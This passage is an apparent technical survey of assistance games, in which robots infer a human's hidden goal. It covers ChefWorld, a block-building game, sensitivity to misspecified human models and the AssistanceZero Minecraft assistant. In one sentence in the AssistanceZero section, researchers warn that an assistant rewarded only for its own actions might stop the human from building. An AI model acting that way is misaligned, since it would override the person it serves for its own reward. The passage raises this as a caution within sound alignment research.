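The proof uses a logic puzzle in which chance and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false. The formula consists of several clauses, and the problem is to decide whether the assistant can make every clause true, whatever chance does. In the assistance version, the human's secret goal is one clause, drawn at random. She sets chance's variables by flipping a coin, the assistant sets the others, and the assistant earns a reward if her clause is true. It learns nothing useful about which clause she has until the end, so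 it can be sure of the reward only if it can make all of them true.

Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because in real life people's actions usually reveal much about their goals. They define an easier version in which the assistant offers help before each of her actions, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. She accepts any offer that suits her goal, and an unsuitable offer does no harm. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even here, but a simple rule now does nearly as well. The assistant offers the help that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probability.

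Each rejected offer then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals that hold at least half of it, the rejection rules those goals out. If the offer suited goals that hold less than half, so did every alternative, including the action she takes instead, and only goals that fit her action survive. The expected number of rejected offers is therefore at most the entropy of the prior, a measure of the assistant's initial uncertainty. For 1,024 equally likely folders, this limit is ten. In some games, the expected number is at least half the entropy for any assistant, so there is limited room for improvement.

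Exact planning can therefore be intractable in theory even when a short-sighted rule works well for a cooperative user. The rule's success depends on bad offers being harmless. In some one-move games, such as those in the repeated assistance game, even near-optimal play is hard to compute. In other games, such as the block-building game, a single round of reasoning about the other player is enough.

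### Cooking with simulated humans

Fisac and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the paper by Malik and colleagues, built an earlier cooking game called ChefWorld. The ingredients are spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast, so the human can't finish either meal alone.

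They look for a fixed point between a noisily rational human's policy and the robot's interpretation of her:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)\big), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\, b(\theta).$$

The equations are circular because Q depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, so Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last round and look for a consistent solution at each step. There may be more than one consistent solution, which brings back the problem of competing conventions. Malik and colleagues say that this method, which divides the possible beliefs into a grid, lacks the optimality guarantee of their own exact method and scales less well than their approximate ones.

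In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. In the second turn, she waits. A literal robot doesn't infer from this that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it concludes that she wants soup, and they complete the meal. The difference comes from how the robot interprets her actions, which are the same in both cases.

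The main experiment used four recipes, all equally likely at the start. It compared two pairs: a literal human with a literal robot, and a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot. The table shows how often each pair cooked the right meal.

| Human's reliability | Literal pair | Pedagogic–pragmatic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

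At β = 1 her choices are so random that neither pair does much better than the 25% chance of guessing the recipe. At β = 5 the pedagogic–pragmatic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the literal pair. At β = 2.5 it does about as well as a literal pair with a perfectly rational human. One reason may be that a noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more depends on her choice. If the robot will act on what it infers, a misleading action has serious consequences, so a human who takes this into account avoids it more reliably.

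These results don't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of interpretation, because both players change at once. Malik and colleagues varied the two players independently in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained robots on four models of the human, then paired each robot with each kind of simulated human.

| Actual human | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes |
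|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

In this larger test, nearly all of the benefit came from the human's teaching rather than the robot's interpretation. A rational human who teaches gets the right meal every time even with a literal robot, provided the robot expects her to make no mistakes. A pragmatic robot does no better under the same conditions, which fits Milli and Dragan's ranking because it allows the two robots to tie. Interpretation can still be decisive in a particular case, as the ChefWorld illustration shows.

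Small differences in the table probably mean little. With a rational literal human, the pragmatic robot did slightly better than the literal robot (74% against 70%), but this is presumably chance, because a literal robot is by definition the best response to a literal human. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with ten kinds of human decision-making, half of which included a bias towards waiting, and again found that teams did much better when the human taught.

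### A pilot with twelve people

Everything so far depends on simulated humans who know how the robot reasons. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, a pragmatic one and a literal one, in games of two rounds with three ingredients. The number of possible recipes ranged from two to five, and each person played once with each robot at each number. The robot moved first, and the person saw its move before choosing.

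Overall, the pragmatic robot did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but with five, the pragmatic robot did significantly better. Ten of the twelve people preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

Malik and colleagues call this strong evidence in the appendix that reports the pilot, but in the main text they call the study very preliminary, which seems closer to the truth. The advantage with five recipes comes from twelve games with each robot. They also told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that did not. These labels could have influenced how people rated the robots, and perhaps how they played.

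Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One said she chose her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot. If people teach even a robot that does not expect it, a designer can count on some useful signals without training anyone. But in Milli and Dragan's test, where the paths were longer and nobody told people how the learner would reason, the pragmatic robot gained nothing from people who were trying to teach. Two rounds of cooking may be short enough for people to see which action will be clearest.

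## The block-building game: a solution in one step, and the cost of misreading the human

In the games Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, the human always has a move that makes her goal clear to the robot, and she gives up nothing by making it. They prove that one round of reasoning about the other player solves these games, so a planner can skip the search that makes the kitchen game hard.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks, and the human goes first. She wants one of two shapes and does not mind where it stands or which way it faces. The robot cannot learn which one she wants from her first block, because both shapes need a block on the ground. The robot then puts a block on top of hers, which both shapes also need. That leaves a tower of two blocks and one more move for each player.

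If she wants the low shape, both remaining blocks belong at the side of the tower. If she wants the tall shape, an L, one block belongs at the side and the other on top. The players gain 1 point for each correct placement and lose 1 for each wrong one.

| She places | Robot places | Payoff if she wants the low shape | Payoff if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
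| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

A literal robot assumes that she places her block as if she were building alone. Someone who wanted the low shape would then put the next block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could start with either placement, so the robot expects her to choose each half the time. If b is the robot's belief in the low shape before she moves, its belief after a side placement is

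$$b' = \frac{b \cdot 1}{b\cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

The robot now has to place the last block. Placing it at the side is worth 2b′ and placing it on top is worth 2(1 − b′), so it chooses the side only if b′ is above one half. That requires b to be above one third.

Suppose b is 0.2 and she wants the low shape. If she places her block at the side, the robot's belief that she wants the low shape rises only to one third, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, because nobody who wanted the low one would do that. It then adds the side block, which also completes the tall shape, so she has no way to get the low one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that she can't correct it in the time available.

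She can't get around this by choosing more carefully. The value 2b/(1 + b) is already the limit for a perfectly rational human, and random errors would only weaken the evidence. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the ceiling for any pair of goals. Suppose k actions are best for her real goal, m are best for the alternative, and the one she takes is on both lists. The literal robot's belief in her real goal then rises to at most

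$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

The evidence is stronger when the alternative goal would have given her more options. If someone who wanted the tall shape could have started in five equally good ways, a side placement would raise the robot's belief that she wants the low shape from 0.2 to about 0.56, and the robot would build the low shape. If m and k are equal, the belief doesn't change, as with her first block. An action can't make the robot certain of her goal if it is also best for another goal the robot considers possible.

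### How levels of reasoning pick a convention

To exceed the ceiling, the robot has to consider that the human may have chosen her placement with the robot in mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason through a short hierarchy of imagined players.

1. The first is a human who acts as if alone.
2. A literal robot interprets her placement on that assumption and responds, usually but not always with the better placement.
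3. A pedagogic human anticipates how that literal robot would respond to each placement, and chooses the one with the best expected result.
4. A pragmatic robot interprets her placement as the pedagogic human's and makes the best response.

Only the pragmatic robot gets built. The other players exist in its calculations.

The method depends on the noise in the literal robot's response. Suppose the literal robot always made the better placement, with b again at 0.2. It would build the tall shape whatever she did. Both placements would be worth 0 to her if she wanted the low shape and 2 if she wanted the tall one, so she would have no reason to teach. The literal robot and the human who acts as if alone would already be in equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1.6. As with the bad equilibrium in the mug example, further best responses are not guaranteed to raise the payoff.

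Noise breaks the tie if the literal robot chooses its placement with β = 1. It then follows her side placement with another one 34% of the time, but follows a top placement with another one only 12% of the time. This gives her the following expected payoffs.

| Her placement | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A pedagogic human therefore places her block at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. The pragmatic robot knows this, so after a side placement the robot is certain that she wants the low shape. This holds for any b between 0 and 1, even if the robot was at first 99% sure of the tall shape.

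The result is a convention that nobody had to agree on beforehand. Fisac and colleagues expected people to settle on the convention that stands out, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify it by starting from a human who acts as if alone. She is already more likely to place her block at the side when she wants the low shape, and the higher levels of reasoning turn this tendency into a rule. The reversed convention, in which she places her block on top to ask for the low shape, is also an equilibrium, but it is worth only 1.6 at b = 0.2 because the signal spoils the shape she wants.

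The amount of noise matters if the human is less than perfectly rational. At β = 1 for the imagined literal robot, a human who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 by placing her block on top instead of at the side. At β = 5, the imagined robot is so reliable that she gains only 0.07. A perfectly rational human would place the block on top in both cases, but one whose own β is 5 would do so 90% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second. In the second case, a side placement raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape only from 0.20 to 0.26, which is less than the literal robot's belief of one third.

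Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below one third, her reliability has to grow exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. If the imagined robot is close to random, her placement hardly affects what the robot does, so she again has little reason to choose one placement over the other when she wants the tall shape. The method therefore works best with an intermediate amount of noise, as Maximum-Entropy IRL did in the grid experiment. The designer has to choose this noise level for a robot that is only imagined.

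### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions:

- for each goal, the pedagogic human's best actions are different from her best actions for every other goal;
- after any of these actions, the players can still earn everything they would have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start.

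They prove that in such a game, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot form an optimal policy pair, provided both players are perfectly rational. The first condition ensures that her action reveals her goal, so from then on the robot can play as if she had told it. The second ensures that the players lose nothing from the robot not knowing the goal at the start. Their payoff therefore equals that of the "hive mind" that knows the goal and chooses for both players, which is the highest payoff any pair of policies can achieve.

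The theorem covers the rest of the game, not just the next move. The method borrows from QMDP, a shortcut for POMDPs that plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step. That assumption holds in an action-separable game, though it is usually too optimistic. The block game is action-separable once the tower is standing, because placing a block at the side for the low shape or on top for the tall one leads to the maximum payoff of 2.

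The algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions as it runs. For every action the human might take, it computes the literal robot's belief and noisy response. It then finds her best actions for each goal. If the same action is among the best for two goals, or if one of the best actions would lower the best payoff still available, it reports that the game is not action-separable. Otherwise it returns a dictionary from actions to goals, which is all the robot needs to interpret her actions.

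The running time is

$$O\big(|\Theta|\,|\mathcal{A}^H|\,|\mathcal{A}^R|\big).$$

With ten goals and ten actions for each player, this product is 1,000. The coordinator in the kitchen game would have 10¹⁰ × 10, or 100 billion, possible instructions to consider in a single round. The formula doesn't include the number of states or rounds, so it must leave out the work of computing each joint action's value for a known goal. In a long task, computing those values requires solving one ordinary MDP per goal.

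Few games meet the conditions. Every goal needs at least one action of its own, so there can't be more goals than human actions, and adding a third shape to the block game would break this condition. The paperclips and staples game fails because it has infinitely many values of θ and only three actions. It would fail the other condition too, because at θ = 0.49 the human had to give up 0.02 to make herself understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the games in which an action narrows down the possible goals without identifying one.

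They also exclude odd moves, such as placing a block far from the tower, reasoning that such moves are very unlikely under either goal. A robot that saw one would typically lose confidence in its interpretation and not act. Their tests are calculations for the two shapes over a range of beliefs and noise levels, with no human participants.

The example is also easier than it looks, because the pragmatic robot places its block at the side whatever the human does. Each shape needs another side block, so this move finishes the low shape after a side placement and the tall one after a top placement. A robot with no beliefs about her, programmed always to place its block at the side, would do just as well. The literal robot does vary its move, and when b is below one third it does so in a way that cancels her choice.

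### If she is not teaching

The pragmatic robot gets the maximum payoff from someone who places her block to inform it. A person who acts as if alone sends the same signals without meaning them. If she wants the tall shape, she places her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the low one. The table gives the average payoffs at b = 0.2, worked out from the game's payoffs. (They do not appear in the paper.)

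| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it satisfies the 80% of people who want that and nobody else. If a fraction q of people teach, whichever shape they want, the pragmatic robot averages 2q + 1.2(1 − q). This is more than 1.6 only if q is above one half. For other beliefs below one third, the pragmatic robot is the better choice when

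$$q > \frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

At b = 0.3, only 14% of people need to teach. At b = 0.05, more than 89% must, because nearly everyone wants the tall shape and a robot that always builds it is rarely wrong. When b is above one third, the two robots behave identically.

The four payoffs follow the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved for literal and pragmatic robots. Their theorem also holds when the payoff is the accuracy of the robot's guess instead of its reward. It extends to higher levels of the hierarchy, where a robot that underestimates her reasoning by one level never does worse than a robot that overestimates it by one level.

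But the theorem only compares the two mistakes. It does not establish which robot is better for a given population, because that depends on how common each mistake would be. In the block game, the inequality for q determines which robot is better.

Milli and Dragan found that 70% of people asked to teach in the coloured-tile task fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Of those only doing the task, 89.7% fitted the literal model better. If 70% of people taught in the block game, the pragmatic robot would average 1.76 at b = 0.2 and beat the literal robot. But the pragmatic robot gained nothing from the real teachers in the coloured-tile task.

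Variation among the teachers accounts for some of this. An even blend of the literal and pedagogic models fitted the group best. When every teacher in Milli and Dragan's simulations used that blend, the pragmatic robot identified the objective 97% of the time. When each simulated teacher instead used the blend that best fitted one real person, the rate fell to 90%.

People also teach in ways that the pedagogic model does not predict. In the three-goal experiment by Ho and colleagues, the model predicted no difference between showing and doing when the goal was in the lower right corner. But people who were showing the goal changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for people who were just doing the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they swerved to make it clearer that they were heading straight for the goal. A robot that assumes every detour follows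 its own signalling convention can easily misread one like this.

Milli and Dragan prove by example that a more accurate model of people can be worse for inference. Their example has two objectives, A and B, and three behaviours, x, y and z. In nine observations, people with objective A do x twice and y once, and people with objective B do y twice and z four times. An accurate model uses exactly these frequencies as its probabilities. A flawed model gets A right but swaps the probabilities of y and z for B. The observed behaviour is four times as likely under the accurate model as under the flawed one.

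Only y leaves doubt about the objective. A robot that starts with even odds and uses the accurate model stays at one half after seeing y, so the probability it gives to the right answer in all three ambiguous cases is (1/2)³, or 0.125. With the flawed model, it gives B a probability of two thirds after y, which raises the product to 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148, so the flawed model makes the robot better at inferring objectives. (The paper prints a different exponent, which would reverse the result, but the exponent used here follows from its data.)

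It does so because the robot's prior is also wrong. The robot assumes that the two objectives are equally common, but six of the nine observations come from people with objective B. The error in the model happens to offset the error in the prior. If the robot had the right prior, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the flawed one 0.128. So improving the robot's model of human behaviour without correcting its other assumptions may make its inferences worse.

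### The case for leaving her in control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this criticism by changing the standard of comparison. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does than a literal robot does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of her is. They also expect it to avoid the overconfidence of literal robots.

In the block game at b = 0.2, for example, the 20% of people who want the low shape never get it from a literal robot, whatever they do. If the robot is instead pragmatic and everyone acts as if alone, 40% of people get the wrong shape, but all of them wanted the tall shape and could have got it by placing their block on top.

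Average payoff is the more relevant standard for a single encounter with a stranger. Control matters more when the same person uses the robot repeatedly, because she can learn from one spoiled build. It also matters when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the low shape, but 60% of people want it. The literal robot averages 0.8. The pragmatic robot, whose behaviour in this game does not depend on the prior, averages 2.0 with teachers and 1.6 with people who act as if alone.

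The reply is weaker outside the block game. In an action-separable game, the human can signal each goal unmistakably without giving anything up. But on the longer coloured-tile paths, even people who were trying to teach had no extra control over the pragmatic robot in practice. She controls a robot that interprets her strictly by a code only if she knows the code, and the evidence from people suggests many know it only roughly.

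### When other parts of the human model are wrong

A robot can be wrong about many things besides whether she is teaching, including what she is able to do. Suppose she can't reach the top of the tower and the robot doesn't know it. She has to place her block at the side, so the placement is no evidence about what she wants. At b = 0.2, the literal robot raises its belief in the low shape to one third, still builds the tall one, and averages 1.6. The pragmatic robot becomes certain that she wants the low shape and averages 0.4.

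*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies errors of this kind, where the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done. In its example, a shopper passes over a cheaper package because she can't judge its quality, and the robot concludes that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes her choice for the one a person with the opposite objective would make, so its beliefs shift strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options the person had may be able to err on the safer side.

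A human's bad decisions need not be a problem if the robot understands them. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know what kind of irrationality a simulated person has with robots that always assume she is noisily rational. When the robot knew the kind, irrationality sometimes made her objective harder to infer and sometimes easier. The harm from wrongly assuming noisy rationality was far greater than any of these differences. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice one at the top. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the reward at the top can't be worth much more to her.

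Since no model of a person will be perfect, designers need to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. The discouraging one applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose objective is very far from the one the robot infers. This person's most likely actions are exactly the ones observed, and she departs from the model only at those actions. She is likely to turn the wheel by exactly the observed angle but unlikely to turn it by almost that angle, which is not how people behave.

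Their encouraging result assumes that behaviour varies smoothly with the objective, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla. If θ* is the true objective and θ̃ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\,\big].$$

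The right side contains the KL divergence between her real policy π* and the assumed one π̃, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when her behaviour depends more sharply on her objective. A better model therefore gives a tighter bound on the error. Hong and colleagues also report a simple navigation problem that violates the smoothness assumption, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound there could infer a badly wrong objective without knowing it.

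In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the error in the robot's inferred objective grew gradually with the error in its model of the human. The simulated people were short-sighted, overestimated their control over a slippery grid, or were still learning the task. The team then recorded ten people playing a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft on a pad and the robot has to infer where the pad is. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as its model of the player moved from a near-perfect pilot towards a policy trained to imitate these players.

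This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the objective was a single number and the model improved by moving directly towards the right answer. A designer who corrects one bias at a time is not guaranteed to move the model directly towards the right answer, as the example with x, y and z shows.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic. They work out which errors can be tolerated by the standard models of human behaviour, including the perfectly rational and noisily rational ones. These models can tolerate some errors, but even a slightly wrong assumption about the person's discount factor, or about what she believes her actions will lead to, can make the inferred reward very wrong.

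This can happen with the discount factor. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 100 steps away. If her discount factor is 0.97, the later reward must be worth about 21 to her. A robot that assumes 0.99 infers that it is worth 2.7. The error of 0.02 compounds at every step, so the robot's estimate is too low by a factor of almost eight.

Hong and colleagues derive an upper limit for this kind of error that grows only in proportion to the difference between the two discount factors, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, the same two discount factors limit the KL divergence to about 667. The KL divergence between a person who always picks the same one of five actions and a person who picks at random is only 1.6, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

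Skalse and Abate also object to the assumptions behind the encouraging bound. The bound measures the distance between two objectives by the numbers that describe them, but two objectives can have similar numbers and lead to different behaviour, or have very different numbers and lead to the same behaviour. It also assumes that only one objective fits the data best, which is seldom true. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption is strong, and say they made it to separate the effect of a wrong model from the effect of ambiguous data. In practice, a robot faces both problems. Skalse and Abate find that ambiguity does no harm under the standard models as long as the robot uses what it learned in the same environment, but they can't guarantee that the inferred objective will carry over to a new one.

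*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for new environments. If the person is slightly mistaken about the objective, or somewhat more or less random than the robot assumes, the inferred reward transfers about as well as her own behaviour does. The result requires that a single objective, close to the true one, explain what she does in every environment. The short-sighted person on the grid might not meet this condition, because what she appears to want depends on how far away each reward is.

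*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most attempts to model people more accurately also assume that people's behaviour stays the same. That assumption fails if someone gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot and places her next block differently, yet the case for leaving her in control depends on her adjusting in this way. Noisy rationality is not a safe default either when a designer has no better model. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants in a Minecraft building game with human models they had not trained on, and the assistants trained on rational or noisily rational models did worst.

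## The Minecraft building game: approximate solution with a learned model of the human

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game far too large for the exact methods that solve the kitchen game. A human and an assistant share a small Minecraft-style world, a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells that each hold air or one of nine kinds of block. The human sees the blueprint of a house, and the assistant doesn't. At each step, each player can wait, move, break a block or place one. Placing a block means choosing both a cell and a kind of block, so there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a small fraction are legal at any moment.

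The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit and set other houses aside for testing, so the assistant has to help with houses it has never seen. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 objectives, but they estimate that there are about 10^400 possible houses in this one, too many for any computer to store a separate probability for each.

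The payoff depends on progress towards the blueprint. If d(s, θ) is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the present state s into the house θ, both players receive

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta),$$

which is +1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each wrong one. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes.) Some kinds of help need little information. The assistant can dig out a foundation as soon as the human has marked its outline, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing what she wants.

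Laidlaw and colleagues train a model of the human to imitate recorded players, then hold it fixed and look for the assistant's best response to it, which means solving an assistance POMDP.

### Why standard reinforcement learning builds almost nothing

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually makes the ones that lead to high reward more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a popular version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO easily learns to build a house it can see. When the house was hidden, the PPO assistant built 0.0% of it, and the simulated human took 203 actions, compared with 200 when she worked alone.

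Early in training, the assistant has learned little about houses, so most of its blocks are wrong. A block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average. If the assistant is right one time in ten, it loses 0.8 per block on average. Standing still loses nothing, so PPO learns to do that instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues think it stays there because the reward is too noisy for it to learn anything subtler. The assistant and the human share the reward, so it also depends on the human's actions, which the assistant affects only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the house sometimes turns out wrong and gets a reward of −1. From this reward alone, the assistant has to learn simultaneously how to predict the house and how to act on its predictions.

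In one set of tests, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 variants of PPO. The best built 7.2% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own actions, with an extra training signal for placing correct blocks. An assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer solving the assistance game, and they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

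Some of the variants also trained the network to predict the house, but none of these built more than 2.8% of it. So besides learning to predict the house, the network needs a way to use its predictions when it chooses an action.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by tree search, simulating many sequences of moves and concentrating on the promising ones. The rules of chess determine which position follows each move and who has won, but an assistant in the building game has no such rules for what the human will do next or whether a given block is correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both.

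The network takes in the history of the game so far, h, and has four outputs:

- an action output, which gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions;
- a value output, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a goal output, which gives, for every cell, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house;
- a human-action output, which gives a probability for each thing the human might do next.

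The goal output makes the huge number of possible houses manageable by giving a separate probability for each of ten kinds of block in each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 probabilities in total. These are enough to value a single placement, because whether a brick is correct in one cell depends only on what the blueprint has in that cell. If the network gives brick a probability of 0.8 there, placing one is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The separate probabilities don't capture that two walls will probably match, but the network makes a new prediction after every action, so a brick placed in one wall can raise the predicted probability of brick in the other.

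To choose an action, the assistant runs a series of simulations.

1. From the current history, it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$
Here Q is the average return from a in the simulations so far, N counts how often the search has tried each action, π is the action output, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the network recommends but the search has seldom tried.
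2. It draws a human action at random from the human-action output and works out the state that would follow.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. It repeats these steps from the new history until it reaches one it hasn't simulated before. There it runs the network and uses the value output instead of simulating further.
5. It updates Q for every action along the way and starts again.

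At the end, it favours the actions that it tried most often.

In step 3, the human's action is evidence about the house. Suppose the network gives brick a probability of 0.3 in some cell, and the search simulates her placing a brick there. She can see the blueprint, so the probability should rise, perhaps to 0.95, which makes her move worth about +0.9 instead of −0.4. The assistant's own move gives no evidence about the house, because the assistant chose it without seeing the blueprint. In this game, AssistanceZero therefore estimates the value of her move using the probabilities after it, and the value of the assistant's move using the probabilities before it. Since each simulated history has its own prediction of the house, the search can also detect when the assistant would gain by watching her for a while before it builds.

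Training alternates between playing and learning. The assistant plays many games with the human model, using the tree search, and the network then adjusts to reduce the loss

$$
\begin{aligned}
L(\phi) = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \Big[\;&\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}}\,\Vert\,\pi^\phi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2\big(\hat V^\phi(h_t)-G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3\log \hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)\\
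&+ \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta\mid h_t)\,\Vert\,\hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5\log\hat p^\phi(a^H_t\mid h_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The λ₁ term pulls the action output towards the choices of the tree search, which are usually better than the network's own. The λ₂ term pulls the value output towards G_t, the reward that followed. The λ₃ and λ₅ terms penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true house and to the human's actual move. The simulator supplies both, so training corrects each of these predictions directly, which PPO's reward doesn't do. The λ₄ term keeps the goal output close to the predictions the network made during play, so that it doesn't overfit to the most recent houses.

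| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

These figures come from houses not seen in training, with the same human model used in training. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and saved the human 42 actions, about a fifth of her work. The last row shows that the trained network does just as well without the search, so AssistanceZero's lead doesn't come from extra computation while it is helping. The search must have helped during training, by giving the network better moves to imitate. Memory was also essential, since a version whose network could not carry information from one step to the next built −0.6% of the house, meaning its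 mistakes slightly outnumbered its correct blocks.

### Choosing a model of the human

An assistant that works very well with a simulated human can still be useless to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three types.

Two of the models were trained by reinforcement learning to build the house for maximum reward. One used AlphaZero, and the other used PPO with a setting that makes it approximately noisily rational. Three more were trained to imitate recordings of real players. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people, who played half of them alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as their assistant. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three models used piKL, which runs a tree search on top of an imitation model. The resulting player pursues reward but stays close to what people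 tend to do.

The comparison used cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower values mean better predictions. The table shows the best imitation and piKL models, which both learned from all 18 games.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
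|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a model that spread its probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score 9.9. The PPO model scores worse because it often gives almost no probability to the actions people take. It also builds in three minutes what takes people about ten. The imitation model predicts single actions best, typically giving about 15% probability to the action the person takes, but it builds too slowly. Small errors take it into situations that no player in the recordings had reached, and there it makes more errors. The piKL model predicts slightly less accurately but builds at close to human speed.

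The balance between imitation and reward is adjustable. A piKL model that gave more weight to reward finished 39% of the house in three minutes and had a cross-entropy of 2.28 for people building alone. One that gave more weight to imitation finished 21% and had a cross-entropy of 1.91. With so little data, the imitation models also needed techniques such as randomly swapping the kinds of block in each recorded state, so that a brick house might become a glass one. This reduced the cross-entropy for people building alone from 2.41 to 1.89.

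Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, and the reward-based models the worst. Pure imitation predicted actions better than piKL, so accuracy in predicting actions was not the only thing that mattered. They used the piKL model trained on all 18 games for the remaining tests.

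### Sixteen people and four conditions

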